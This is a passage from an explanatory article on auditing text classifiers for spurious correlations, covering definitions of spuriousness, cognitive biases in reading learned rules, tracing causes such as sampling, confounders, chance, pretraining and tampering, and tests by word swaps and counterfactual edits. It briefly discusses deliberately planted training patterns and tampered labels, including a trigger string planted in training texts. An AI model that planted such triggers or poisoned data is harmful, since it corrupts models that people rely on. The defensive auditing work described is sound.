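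However, the right answer in this experiment was always to accept the word as evidence. A pie chart for "Afghanistan" in a badly chosen set of film reviews would look just as convincing as one for "fit". The experiment shows how to help people understand a sound rule, but not how to help them reject a spurious one. Qu and colleagues warn that numbers alone may persuade people that a model is right without helping them understand why.

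The study also does not show how often surprising rules are sound, because the researchers deliberately looked for sound ones. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) gives a less favourable figure from outside text classification. A language model listed unexpected relationships in models that predict patients' outcomes, and about one in nine held in later patients, twice the rate for random pairs.

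Some rules are only partly sound. Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, studied 800 genuine and 800 fake reviews of Chicago hotels, and in these reviews the word "Chicago" is a strong sign of a fake. Their explanation is that people who invent a review tend to give the hotel's full name, including the city. That habit may be general, but a fake review of a Houston hotel would say "Houston" instead.

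The researchers had language models suggest the patterns behind 30 predictive words and scored every review on nine of the patterns. A classifier trained on the scores for Chicago hotels did better on hotels in three other cities than one trained on words. This supports the nine patterns as a group, but it doesn't test the explanation for "Chicago" separately. The rule may work well for Chicago hotels and fail elsewhere, so whether it needs repair depends on where the model will be used.

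### When an expected rule is spurious

Surprise and spuriousness can combine in four ways.

| | Genuine | Spurious |
|---|---|---|
| **Surprising** | "Problems" predicts praise in product reviews | "Cat" is a strong clue to whether one sentence follows from another |
| **Expected** | "Great" predicts praise in product reviews | "Nobody" predicts that two sentences contradict each other |

Both spurious examples come from SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with the same three labels as MNLI. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) uses them to show how much a single word can reveal about the label. Anyone who saw the rule about "cat" would suspect a fault, because cats have nothing to do with logic. The rule about "nobody" is harder to recognize as spurious, because negative words often deny something. It fails because the label depends on how the two sentences relate.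 "Nobody is in the street" follows from "The street is empty", but a model that answers "contradiction" whenever it finds "nobody" will get this pair wrong.

A search for surprising rules misses spurious rules that people expect. In film reviews, for example, a model could learn that the name of an admired director, such as "Spielberg", predicts praise. The rule is easy to believe, but it is spurious because a review of a Spielberg film can be scathing.

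People's habits make this gap worse. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), a think-aloud study of how people use explanations, found that participants used their intuition about features to discredit predictions they believed were wrong. If disagreement prompts this scrutiny, predictions that seem right may receive little of it. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (2023) argues that explanations can draw attention to the feature that conflicts with a person's beliefs and away from other relevant features. An auditor who sees both "cat" and "nobody" in a list may therefore investigate "cat" and ignore "nobody".

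To avoid this, an auditor can list the strongest rules, surprising or not, and ask whether the task justifies each one. Researchers disagree about what counts as justification.

### The dispute over what "spurious" means

Gardner and colleagues take the strictest position. They argue that in a language-understanding task, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. They call a task a competency problem if no individual feature gives any information about the label. With two equally common labels, this means that

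P(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every word i.

Gardner and colleagues' reason is that the meaning of a text comes from how its words combine. A reviewer can use "amazing" sarcastically or after "not", so a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by that word alone. They accept that most film reviews containing "amazing" are positive, and that a system built only for accuracy would benefit from using the word. But they think the correlation reflects how often reviewers use the word in praise and doesn't show whether a model understands a review.

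They also model how such correlations arise. Imagine an ideal source of reviews in which "amazing" is equally common in praise and complaint. Someone collects reviews from it, but discards each negative review containing the word with probability r and draws another. Among the collected reviews,

P(positive | "amazing") = 1/(2 − r).

If r is 0.5, for example, 100 positive and 100 negative reviews with the word become 100 and 50, so two thirds are positive. Collecting more reviews in the same way does not bring the share back to one half. It only makes the imbalance easier to detect, as this test statistic shows:

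z = (p̂ − 0.5) / √(0.25/n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs and p̂ is the share of those occurrences with the given label. For SNLI, which has three labels, Gardner and colleagues replaced 0.5 with one third and adjusted the formula accordingly. They used a strict threshold to account for testing 28,000 words at once. In a task with two labels, the same threshold would require a z of about 5, which a word with r = 0.5 would reach after about 220 occurrences. A word with r = 0.1, which makes the share only 53%, would need roughly 9,000.

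In a large dataset, even a slight bias in a common word becomes detectable. The two words most strongly associated with SNLI's "neutral" label were "for" and "to". Models learn these weak associations too. Gardner and colleagues gave single words to ALBERT, a relative of BERT, after training it on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words most associated with it and the 50 least associated. The label's average probability was 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points higher for the most associated words. They caution that a word may affect a model's prediction differently in a full sentence.

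The test cannot distinguish a good clue from a bad one, and neither can the definition that Ravuru and Srivastava start from. "Afghanistan" appears in 50 reviews, 45 of them negative, which gives it a z of about 5.7. It therefore fails the test, as "amazing" would in any large set of reviews. Eisenstein (2022) replies in *Informativeness and Invariance* that these two correlations differ in an important way.

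Eisenstein separates two properties. A pattern is *informative* if knowing that it is present changes the probability of a label. A label is *invariant* to a pattern if changing the pattern does not change the correct label. Eisenstein uses an artificial language to show that neither property determines whether the other holds. Every review in this language consists of a food, a verb and a description, as in "The pizza / was / delicious". The verb and the description alone determine the sentiment.

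In Eisenstein's example, reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi. Positive pizza reviews and negative sushi reviews each have a probability of (1 + α)/4, and the other two combinations each have a probability of (1 − α)/4. If α is 0.6, these probabilities are 40% and 10%, so 80% of pizza reviews are positive and the word "pizza" is informative. But "The sushi was delicious" is as positive as "The pizza was delicious", so the label is invariant to the food. A model that relied on "pizza" would do badly among reviewers who prefer sushi, for whom α is negative.

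The other half of the example concerns negation. Suppose half of the reviews are positive. Nine tenths of the positive reviews use "was delicious" and the rest use "wasn't disappointing". Seven tenths of the negative reviews use "was disappointing" and the rest use "wasn't delicious". The table compares this collection with a perfectly balanced one.

| Wording | Sentiment | Share of reviews | Share if balanced |
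|---|---|---|---|
| was delicious | Positive | 45% | 25% |
| wasn't disappointing | Positive | 5% | 25% |
| was disappointing | Negative | 35% | 25% |
| wasn't delicious | Negative | 15% | 25% |

In the first collection, 75% of the reviews with "delicious" are positive and 75% of those with "wasn't" are negative, so both words are informative. In the balanced collection, each word in the table is equally common in positive and negative reviews, so none is informative on its own, as Gardner and colleagues require. But changing "delicious" to "disappointing", or "was" to "wasn't", still reverses the sentiment.

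Balance therefore doesn't show which words matter. Balanced data would also be very unnatural, since half of all satisfied customers would have to write that the food "wasn't disappointing". Eisenstein concludes that researchers should try to remove correlations in which a pattern predicts the label but changing the pattern wouldn't change the label. Finding these correlations requires knowledge of the task, because word frequencies cannot show what would happen if someone changed a word.

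This criterion is more useful to an auditor. It classifies "Afghanistan" as spurious, but not "great". It doesn't classify "problems" as spurious either, since changing "no problems" to "no benefits" turns praise into complaint. But it also fails to flag "nobody", because removing that word often changes whether a sentence contradicts another, so the label is not invariant to it. Eisenstein acknowledges that his criterion can't separate negation from words such as "delicious", even though negation in sentence pairs helped start the research on spurious correlations in text. The stricter standard avoids this problem because it treats all single-word clues as spurious.

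Much of the disagreement comes from different aims. Gardner and colleagues want to know whether a model understands language, and a model can use even a reliable clue such as "amazing" to succeed without that understanding. Eisenstein is more concerned with which correlations will fail on new kinds of text. Someone repairing a sentiment classifier usually shares Eisenstein's concern, and would gain little from a model that ignored "amazing".

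### How people misread rules

People have to judge whether a rule is surprising and whether it is spurious, and their judgment is fallible. In *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation*, Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018) consider how twenty known biases could affect how people interpret learned rules. Most of the evidence comes from general psychology, and they note that researchers still need to test the effects on machine-learned rules.

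One bias is to judge a rule by how often it is right and neglect how many cases support it. Kliegr and colleagues illustrate this with two rules about films, one right 80% of the time and the other right 90% of the time but with a tenth of the support. If the first is right for 80 films out of 100 and the second for 9 out of 10, the second looks better. Yet the 95% confidence interval runs from about 71% to 87% for the first and from about 60% to 98% for the second. A rare name appears in few cases, so it can produce a startling rule by chance. Kliegr and colleagues recommend showing counts, such as "9 out of 10", because psychologists have found that people make fewer errors with counts than with percentages.

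People also confuse a conditional probability with its inverse. "Most reviews that mention Afghanistan are negative" is easy to mistake for "most negative reviews mention Afghanistan", which would make the rule seem far more important than it is. People also find a claim more plausible when it is repeated, even when it is reworded, so a list with dozens of overlapping rules about camels may seem to contain more evidence than it does. Confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, is another reason to worry about spurious rules that look sensible.

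Extra detail can make a rule more convincing. Fürnkranz and colleagues collected nearly 3,000 judgments of learned rules from 390 people. They found no evidence that people prefer shorter rules, and in two of four subject areas people preferred longer ones. So an auditor might accept a rule about "Afghanistan" more readily if it also mentioned "war" and "documentary", even though fewer reviews would support it.

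Even a simple display of which words matter can mislead. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 people 150 sentences from reviews, with words shaded supposedly by their importance to a model but actually at random. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model on a scale from 1 to 7, giving 7,500 ratings.

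The shading had the largest effect on the ratings, as it should, but word length also affected them. Ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell. Words with strong positive or negative sentiment received higher ratings than the shading justified, which suggests that participants partly reported what they would have found important. One participant gave a shaded full stop only 3 out of 7 because they could not see why it would matter. An auditor who reasons this way would discount the clues that reveal a shortcut.

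The effect of word length is better established than the effect of sentiment. Schuff and colleagues found it again in a German study with a fact-checking task, and in a third study that used importance scores from a real model. They did not test sentiment in the German study, and its effect was not significant in the third. Replacing the shading with bar charts removed the influence of word length. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues later found that marking a word's neighbors also changes how important the word seems (*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, 2023).

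There is less direct evidence that people invent reasons for rules. Qu and colleagues cite the random-shading study as an example, but its ratings measured how important people thought the words were, not their reasons for thinking so. Their own experiment comes closer, because participants were asked to list situations that supported the direction they had chosen for a word, and those without help had chosen the wrong direction half the time.

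## Tracing a surprising rule to its cause

Anyone can make up a plausible reason for a rule, so an auditor needs evidence that could prove the reason wrong. Most of that evidence is in the training data: where the texts came from, who labelled them, and what else the texts with the pattern have in common. The repair depends on the cause. If the fault lies in how the reviews were collected, better reviews can fix it, but they may do little about an association the model learned in pretraining.

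### An invented example

Consider an invented example in which a company trains a model to predict star ratings from 10,000 restaurant reviews. Of these, 2,000 come from a site where people post complaints and 8,000 from a general review site. Ratings average 2 stars on the complaints site and 4 on the general site. The word "Portuguese" occurs in 400 of the complaints and 100 of the general reviews.

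| Source | Reviews with "Portuguese" | Their mean rating | Reviews without it | Their mean rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints site | 400 | 2.00 | 1,600 | 2.00 | 0 |
| General site | 100 | 4.00 | 7,900 | 4.00 | 0 |
| Both together | 500 | 2.40 | 9,500 | 3.66 | −1.26 |

The bottom row follows from the two above it:

(400 × 2 + 100 × 4) / 500 = 2.40

(1,600 × 2 + 7,900 × 4) / 9,500 = 3.66

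A model that sees only whether the word is present will therefore learn that "Portuguese" lowers a rating by 1.26 stars. Yet on each site, reviews with the word are exactly as favourable as reviews without it. The gap comes entirely from the mixture of sites. The complaints site supplied 80% of the reviews with the word but only 16.8% of the others, and its ratings are 2 stars lower:

(0.800 − 0.168) × (2 − 4) = −1.26

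This makes the rule a sampling artefact, and a random test set would contain it too.

With more than a few sources, a regression is easier than a table. The auditor fits

rating = a + b × (contains "Portuguese") + c × (from the complaints site)

and here gets a = 4, b = 0 and c = −2. Once the equation accounts for the site, the word has no effect left.

Real ratings would not give a gap of exactly zero. If ratings on each site have a standard deviation of 1 star, the gap on the general site can be estimated from its 100 reviews with the word only to within about 0.2 stars. That is enough to reject a gap of 1.26, but not to rule out a slight prejudice against Portuguese restaurants.

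The comparison can also miss selection within a single source. If the company had copied the general site's reviews of Portuguese restaurants from a page that listed the lowest ratings first, the gap would persist within that site even though sampling caused it.

Other causes can produce the same kind of rule, and they need different checks.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
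| Biased selection of texts | Compare texts with and without the word within each source | The gap shrinks or disappears |
| Hidden third factor | Compare cases that are alike in the suspected factor | The gap shrinks or disappears |
| Chance | Apply the rule to new texts from the same source | The gap disappears |
| Pretraining | Keep the labelled data and change the pretrained model | The rule changes |
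| Tampering | Read the texts and look up their authors, dates and labels | Wrong labels, copied wording or a sudden burst of texts |

### Biased selection of texts

Comparing texts within each source works only if labels vary within a source. They don't in NELA-GT-2019, a collection of 1.12 million news articles from 260 outlets, because every article has its outlet's label. The collection's makers based those labels on the verdicts of seven fact-checking websites. Bašić, Fuckner and Wiggers (2022), in *Explainable Misinformation Detection from Text*, therefore held out entire outlets. They prepared two datasets, each with 10,000 training articles. They split one at random, so the same outlets supplied both training and test articles. In the other, no outlet supplied both.

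DistilBERT's accuracy was 91.3% with the random split and 75.4% on unfamiliar outlets. A logistic regression model that used sequences of one to three words fell from 83.8% to 74.5%, so DistilBERT's lead shrank from 7.5 percentage points to 0.9. Some of the drop may have occurred because the new outlets covered different subjects. But the logistic regression model's weights support the explanation that the models learned to recognize outlets. Its third most important feature was "tass", the name of a Russian state news agency, and its top 30 also included "ap", "natural news" and "breitbart".

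The researchers also analyzed the same linear model with SHAP, a common method for estimating how much each word contributes to a prediction. "Tass" was the only one of these outlet names in SHAP's top 50, at 30th. An auditor who relied on SHAP could easily have missed the rules that most needed tracing.

Sometimes a collection's selection criteria explain a rule. In one of Beranová and colleagues' citation models, the most important phrases were very general ones such as "east respiratory syndrome". They think this is probably an artefact of CORD-19, which includes articles for their relevance to the COVID-19 virus. A check within sources would not reveal this, because the criteria apply to the whole collection. The auditor has to read how the compilers chose the articles and, ideally, test the rule on articles they would have rejected.

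### A hidden third factor

The best-known example of a surprising rule comes from tables of hospital records rather than text. Rich Caruana and colleagues described it in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). A rule-learning program had found that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients, the opposite of what doctors would expect. The rule arose because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment reduced their risk of dying.

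The rule described the records correctly, and it would probably have held for new patients at the same hospitals. But it would be dangerous in a model that helps decide who can safely go home, because the model could deny patients with asthma the intensive care that had kept earlier patients alive. The restaurant example also involves a third factor, the website, but there the company created the problem by mixing two sources. Intensive care is part of how hospitals treat asthma, so a larger or more representative sample of records would contain the same pattern.

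The auditor can check by comparing patients who received the same care, but even this can mislead. Patients without asthma usually have to be very ill to reach intensive care, so those with asthma may still look safer there, even if asthma raises the risk for any given patient. The auditor therefore also needs to know how ill the patients were when they arrived.

In the COVID-19 citation study, Beranová and colleagues tested whether the pattern in the rules about authors' names extended beyond those few rules. They used a program to assign a likely nationality, and from it a continent, to each name that occurred in at least 32 articles. Articles by authors with names classed as Asian were less often highly cited than those by authors with names classed as European, a statistically significant difference.

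However, the researchers adjusted for an article's age but not for its journal's rank, and measures of journal quality were their strongest predictors of citations. If authors with non-western names publish more often in lower-ranked journals, their names will predict low citation counts even if nobody considers names when citing. Beranová and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis on journals of similar rank.

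*What is in a Name?*, a post on the international politics blog Duck of Minerva, applies this kind of check to another possible factor, where authors work. In its data, 1,079 articles whose first author had an uncommon first name by US standards averaged 17.7 citations, while 2,387 articles by authors with common names averaged 29.5. Location could contribute to this gap if authors with uncommon names more often work outside the United States and have fewer contacts there. Among authors at US institutions, the gap was still nearly 10 citations, so location explains little of it. Seniority, subject and journal could still account for the rest.

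Affiliation may matter more in other fields. Researchers writing in Asia Times report that a US affiliation for the lead author reduces the citation bias against Chinese authors by 16%. If scientists overlook colleagues with unfamiliar names, a rule that such names predict few citations is accurate. The rule becomes a fault when someone uses the predicted citations to judge research quality.

### Chance in rare words

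A gap of 1.26 stars across 500 reviews is far too large to be a coincidence, but the same gap across five reviews means very little. In the restaurant example, a standard deviation of 1 star within each site implies a standard deviation of about 1.28 stars for all the reviews together, so the mean of five random reviews has a standard error of 1.28/√5 = 0.57 stars. About 2.8% of words that occur in five reviews would therefore show a gap of at least 1.26 stars in either direction by chance. Among 10,000 such words, chance would produce about 280 rules, and some of them are bound to look surprising. For words that occur in 50 reviews, the expected number is practically zero.

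A minimum count therefore removes most accidents, but some can remain when there are many candidate rules. CBA had 178,098 candidates for the citation data. Even if none reflected a real pattern, a one-in-a-hundred coincidence would occur about 1,780 times.

The name "Susanna" shows how to allow for this. It appeared on 36 articles, and 32 of them were highly cited, compared with about half of all articles. A fair coin would give a split at least this uneven about twice in a million attempts. Even among the 162 names and combinations of names that Beranová and colleagues examined, a coincidence of this size was very unlikely. But the calculation assumes that the 36 articles are independent. If one successful researcher wrote them all, they are almost no evidence about other people named Susanna, so the auditor should count authors as well as articles.

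The most direct way to check whether a rule is a chance pattern is to apply it to new texts from the same source. A chance pattern will usually disappear, while the "Portuguese" rule and the asthma rule would both still hold. If there are no new texts, the auditor can shuffle the labels, repeat the whole search and count the rules that are as strong as the suspicious one. If the shuffled data produce nearly as many such rules as the original data, the suspicious rule may be due to chance.

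### Associations inherited from pretraining

A rule may have no basis in the labelled texts. The 2017 ConceptNet tutorial *How to make a racist AI without really trying*, by the computer scientist Robyn Speer, illustrates this with a sentiment classifier. The classifier uses GloVe, a published set of word vectors, which are lists of numbers learned from web pages so that words used in similar ways have similar numbers. Speer trained a logistic regression model to separate the vectors of words on a standard positive list from those on a negative list, and it classified 95% of held-out words correctly. The program scores a sentence by averaging the scores of its words, and positive scores mean positive sentiment.

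"Let's go get Italian food" scored 2.04, while the same sentence scored 1.41 with "Chinese" and 0.39 with "Mexican". The program splits the sentence into six pieces and averages their scores, so the difference of 1.65 between the Italian and Mexican sentences means that the scores of the two words differ by about 9.9. That is more than half the distance between "unpopular" (−7.9) and "easygoing" (8.7). The labelled data consisted of words like these and contained no restaurant reviews, so the gap must come from the word vectors.

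Speer also tried adding 800 neutral words as a third class, and the results hardly changed. Reimers blamed DistilBERT's country scores on the lack of a neutral class. Speer's model was much simpler, but its results suggest that adding such a class would not necessarily have closed the gap between those scores.

A recent study from Prague uses the same arithmetic to explain why a word matters to a model. Dvořáčková, Joachimiak and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining word embeddings with perfect fidelity*, predict whether a research article will be highly cited. They represent each abstract by the average of its word vectors and train a logistic regression model on these averages. To find the importance of a word, they apply the model to an abstract that consists of that word alone. They call the method SMER (Self-Model Rated Entities). If λ stands for the logarithm of the predicted odds, then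 for an abstract A with N words

λ(A) = (1/N) × [λ(w₁) + λ(w₂) + … + λ(w_N)]

The word scores therefore reproduce the model's prediction exactly, without a surrogate. In an abstract of 100 words, replacing a word that scores −1 with one that scores 4 raises the total by 5/100 = 0.05.

SMER shows exactly how much each word contributes to a prediction. It does not show how the word came to be associated with citations, although *How AI Identifies Words That Predict Higher Citation Rates of Research Articles*, a summary for general readers from the Prague University of Economics and Business, presents the work as also explaining the reasons behind a prediction. For example, the COVID-19 drug nirmatrelvir received a score of 0.99 although no labelled abstract mentioned it, so the score must come from words with similar vectors and not from the citations of articles about the drug. An auditor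 who finds a surprising score of this kind should look up those words. Dvořáčková and colleagues did this for another drug, imdevimab, and found mostly other antibody drugs and alternative names for the same ones.

The model's main score was an AUC of 0.77, the probability that it ranks a highly cited article above a little-cited one. The test used only the most-cited 5% of articles and the least-cited 5%, although the university's summary describes the result as telling above-average articles from below-average ones. When the researchers trained the model on articles from 2018 and 2019 and tested it on articles from 2020, it did no better than guessing. They attribute this to the pandemic, which changed what scientists cited. A word can therefore predict citations merely because of when the data was collected.

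Neither the study nor the summary reports a rule about nationality. The researchers left out authors' names and other metadata because their earlier study, which included the rules about names, had shown that such information can introduce bias.

Labelled data and pretraining can also push a model in the same direction. Ahn and Oh (2021), in *Mitigating Language-Dependent Ethnic Bias in BERT*, studied a standard collection of online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. For each country's name, they measured the share of toxic comments among the training comments that mention it. They then trained BERT on the collection and counted the harmless test comments that it labelled toxic.

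| Country named | False alarms among harmless test comments | Toxic share of training comments |
|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | 12.9% | 6.5% |
| Iraq | 10.3% | 4.2% |
| Iran | 8.4% | 8.1% |
| France | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Ireland | 2.1% | 2.8% |
| Italy | 1.7% | 2.0% |

The three Middle Eastern and Central Asian countries are higher in both columns, which fits the idea that the model learned the association from its training comments. But comments that mention Iraq set off more false alarms than those that mention Iran, even though Iran's toxic share is almost twice as high. The difference could come from pretraining or from other words in those comments, such as "bomb". Chance is also hard to rule out, because Ahn and Oh don't give the number of comments behind their percentages.

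They also examined BERT models that had only been pretrained on unlabelled text, with no labels for toxicity or sentiment. They had each model fill in the blank in "A person from ___ is an enemy" and adjusted the results for how likely the model was to name each country regardless of the sentence. The English model favoured America most, then Iraq, then Syria. The Korean model strongly favoured Japan, which once occupied Korea. These associations must therefore come from pretraining.

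Köksal, Yalcin and colleagues (2023), in *Language-Agnostic Bias Detection in Language Models with Bias Probing*, went further and compared such associations with the pretraining text itself. Their method, LABDet, works as follows:

1. Take a pretrained model and keep its parameters fixed.
2. Train a small sentiment classifier on its output, using more than 3,500 artificial sentences such as "This experience is making me feel happy". None of them mentions a nationality.
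3. Give the classifier neutral sentences such as "This Syrian person is neutral", and subtract the score of the same sentence with the nationality masked.

Because the labelled sentences contain no nationalities, any difference between nationalities must come from the pretrained model. A Dutch model scored −0.40 for Turks and 0.40 for Greeks on one sentence, while a Turkish model scored 0.16 for Turks and −0.17 for Greeks.

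For the English version of BERT, Köksal and colleagues collected every sentence in its pretraining text that named one of 30 nationalities or broader groups. They masked the name and had another model rate how positive the rest of the sentence was. The average ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with LABDet's scores. The researchers say this strongly suggests a causal relationship, and it is the most direct evidence of one for nationality words. But the ratings account for only about 35% of the variation in the scores. "Vietnamese" appeared in some of the least positive sentences and still scored slightly above zero.

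These scores partly test Géron's explanation for the film-review model. "German" scored −0.21, and Köksal and colleagues, like Géron, point to the world wars. But "Afghan" scored 0.06, slightly better than no nationality, while the film-review model gave Afghanistan a probability of only 0.08. The comparison is loose because the models and sentences differ, but it suggests that pretraining may not be the whole explanation. Training a different pretrained model on SST-2 would show whether the gap depends on the pretrained model. To find out whether the reviews contribute, one could train the same pretrained model on a copy of SST-2 with the country names masked.

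A fault inherited from a pretrained model can stay hidden until someone breaks down the errors by source. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) describes PubMedCLIP, an image model trained without labels on a very large collection of X-ray scans. A COVID-19 classifier built on it had a false-alarm rate of 40% on images from one source, which its overall accuracy concealed. PubMedCLIP treated scans as similar because of text-like annotations on them, and the classifier inherited this fault.

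The evidence on nationality words comes from word vectors and BERT-family models, which are old by the field's standards. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) examines a related problem in a newer language model, Google's Gemma 3. It introduces a method for estimating how much each training stage contributes to the finished model's behaviour. The researchers trained Gemma 3 to recognise toxic comments, with demographic identity as the spurious feature, and identified the stages that contributed most to the model predicting that feature. Retraining without those stages weakened the association. This is more informative than comparing word counts because the researchers changed the suspected cause and observed the result. But the feature was demographic identity in general, so the experiment doesn't establish whether newer models treat "Mexican" and "Italian" differently.

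### Deliberate tampering

Someone may also have planted the pattern. In the restaurant example, a rival could have posted 400 fake complaints about Portuguese restaurants. If those complaints averaged 2 stars, like the others on the site, the table would be the same. The table shows that the rule comes from the complaints site, but not why so many complaints there mention Portuguese food. To find out, the auditor has to read the complaints and look for repeated wording, new accounts or a burst of posts in the same week.

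Tampering with labels leaves a different trace, such as a one-star rating on a review full of praise. *Statistically Testing Training Data for Unwanted Error Patterns using Rule-Oriented Regression* (2025) proposes a way to search for such contradictions. Instead of extracting rules from the data, experts write down the rules they expect before they see the data. A restaurant critic might write "if a review says the food was delicious, the rating is high". The method turns each rule, or set of rules, into a function f that gives a number between 0 and 1, and fits the regression

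y = β₀ + β₁f₁(x) + β₂f₂(x) + … + β_m f_m(x) + ε

where x describes an item in the data, y is its label and ε is the error. A negative coefficient β means that the labels tend to go against the expert's rule, so either the rule or the labels may be wrong. Another warning sign is a pair of rules with the same condition and opposite conclusions that both turn out to be statistically significant. This can happen when two people label the data with different ideas of what a term means, or when someone working in a large spreadsheet fills in the wrong row.

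Writing the rules in advance prevents the auditor from adjusting expectations to fit the results, but it also limits the search to patterns that someone thought of. A restaurant critic would have no reason to write a rule about "one two three four", the string that Zhang and colleagues planted in their training texts. A coefficient can also have the wrong sign without reflecting a spurious correlation, as it would for the word "problems" in Qu and colleagues' product reviews.

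## Testing whether the model depends on the pattern

A pattern can predict a label in the training data without affecting the trained model. The model may have learned better evidence that makes the pattern redundant, or the pattern may be too rare to have much influence on training. A model can also depend on a pattern that is absent from its labelled data. Speer's classifier scored Mexican food below Italian food although its labelled data mentioned neither. Tracing a rule to its source is therefore not enough to establish whether the model uses it, and researchers have to test the model itself.

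The odds ratio describes only the data. If *a* texts with the pattern have the label and *b* don't, and *c* texts without the pattern have the label and *d* don't, the odds ratio is (*a*/*b*) / (*c*/*d*).

A high odds ratio can mean little if it rests on only a few examples. In MNLI, the collection of sentence pairs, Ravuru and Srivastava found a pattern in which the first sentence contains "always", "all" or "every" and the second contains "never", "none" or "no". Its odds ratio for contradiction is 10.01, the highest of their ten patterns. But the published figures imply that it occurred in only about six of some 1,500 held-out pairs, five of them contradictions. The odds of contradiction were 5 to 1 with the pattern and roughly 1 to 2 without it, which gives a ratio of 10. If one of those five pairs had carried another label, the ratio would have been about 4.

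### Swapping one word

The simplest test changes one word in a sentence and keeps the rest the same, as the DistilBERT example did with France and Afghanistan. Any change in the prediction must then come from that word. But one sentence is weak evidence of how the model treats others, and an artificial sentence may be unlike the text the model normally handles.

Barriere and Cifuentes (2024), in *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity*, swapped names in real text. They took 8,891 random English tweets, used a program to find people's names, and replaced these with names common in a particular country. (They often call these "country names", but they are names of people.) They made 50 random versions of each tweet for each country, ran them through four widely used classifiers, and measured how the number of tweets in each class changed from the originals.

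| Names common in | Negative sentiment | Positive sentiment | Anger | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +5.4% | −4.6% | +2.7% | +23.5% | +4.8% |
| India | +7.9% | −4.4% | +8.7% | +10.0% | −1.6% |
| France | +7.7% | −4.0% | −2.5% | +10.5% | +0.1% |
| Poland | +3.4% | −6.3% | −2.4% | +9.5% | −1.3% |
| Morocco | +4.2% | −5.2% | +60.3% | +2.0% | −4.9% |

The effect of Moroccan names on anger is hard to explain away. The sentiment results need more careful interpretation, because names from every country, including Britain and the United States, made the tweets look more negative to the classifier. Barriere and Cifuentes suspect that the edited tweets are slightly unnatural and that this lowers their scores. If so, it is fairer to compare countries with each other than to compare edited tweets with the originals. The classifier labelled fewer tweets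 negative with Moroccan names than with British ones.

The percentages also exaggerate changes in rare classes. British names raised the number of tweets labelled as hate speech by 23.5% but lowered the number given other labels by only 0.2%, so the classifier must have originally labelled about 1% of the tweets as hate speech.

Some of the effect may come from unfamiliar names in general, not only from the nationality a name suggests. Among versions of the same tweet, those that the underlying language model rated as less probable tended to get less positive predictions, with a correlation of about −0.14.

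Word swaps also work on newer language models, but these models can refuse to answer, which a classifier can't do. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) put names from seven nationality groups into reasoning questions and compared the results with the same questions about "X" and "Y". For 23 of 29 models, scores with names from any group differed from scores with letters by at most 4.7 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1:7b was the clear exception, scoring 13 to 34 points lower with names. Its accuracy on the questions it answered varied by about six points between nationalities, but it refused 46% of the questions with Indian names and 87% of those with Japanese names. A tester who counted only answered questions would have missed most of the difference.

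### Texts in which the pattern and the label disagree

Another test needs no editing. If a model treats "Afghanistan" as a sign of a negative review, it should make more mistakes on positive reviews that mention the country than on other positive reviews. For a pattern associated with label y, the tester compares two rates:

r_present = P(model predicts y | pattern present, correct label is not y)

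r_absent = P(model predicts y | pattern absent, correct label is not y)

If a model labels 30 of 100 positive reviews that mention Afghanistan as negative, but only 10% of other positive reviews, there is reason to suspect that it relies on the word. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, call texts in which a spurious word points to the wrong label the minority group. Their classifiers did worse on these texts than on the majority group, in which the word points to the correct label.

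The higher error rate might still come from other words that often accompany the country's name, such as "harrowing". Ravuru and Srivastava's results suggest that this problem matters in practice, because all ten of their MNLI patterns passed a test of this kind on both BERT and RoBERTa, including those that their later edits did not confirm.

Disagreements are easier to find in texts from another source. In *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning*, Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues (2023) tested an MNLI-trained RoBERTa model on ANLI, a harder collection of sentence pairs. When the second sentence contained "not", the model predicted a contradiction 55% of the time, and its F1 score was 55.6 points lower than on ANLI as a whole.

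The same method flagged "worst" and "Excellent" as shortcuts in a sentiment model. Haraguchi and colleagues point out that many neutral reviews in their outside data mix praise and complaints. Such reviews are hard to classify whatever words they contain, so a drop in performance doesn't prove that the flagged word caused it.

### Counterfactual edits

A counterfactual edit removes or swaps the pattern in a real text while leaving the correct label unchanged. If the model relies on the pattern, its probability for the associated label should fall. For text j, the change is

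Δpⱼ = p(y | edited text j) − p(y | original text j)

and the mean change over n texts is

Δp̄ = (1/n) Σ Δpⱼ

For example, if the probability of "contradiction" falls from 0.90 to 0.75 in one pair, from 0.60 to 0.58 in another and from 0.80 to 0.79 in a third, the mean change is −0.06, or −6 percentage points. A paired t-test then compares the mean with the variation between texts:

t = Δp̄ / (s/√n)

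where s is the standard deviation of the changes. Each text serves as its own comparison, so differences between texts that do and don't contain the pattern can't distort the result.

Some researchers instead use "counterfactual" for edits meant to change the correct label. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked people to change as little of a text as possible while making a different label correct. A good model's prediction should change after such an edit, but not after one that preserves the label. Classifiers trained on the original texts did badly on the revised ones.

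An edit seldom changes only one thing. A language model that rewrites a sentence to remove a word may also correct its grammar or alter its tone. *RATE* (2024) addresses this problem for reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. It rewrites each answer to change one attribute, then rewrites the result to change the attribute back. If the first rewrite had altered nothing else, the final version would get the same score as the original, so any difference between the two scores helps to correct for unintended changes.

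### Ten patterns in MNLI

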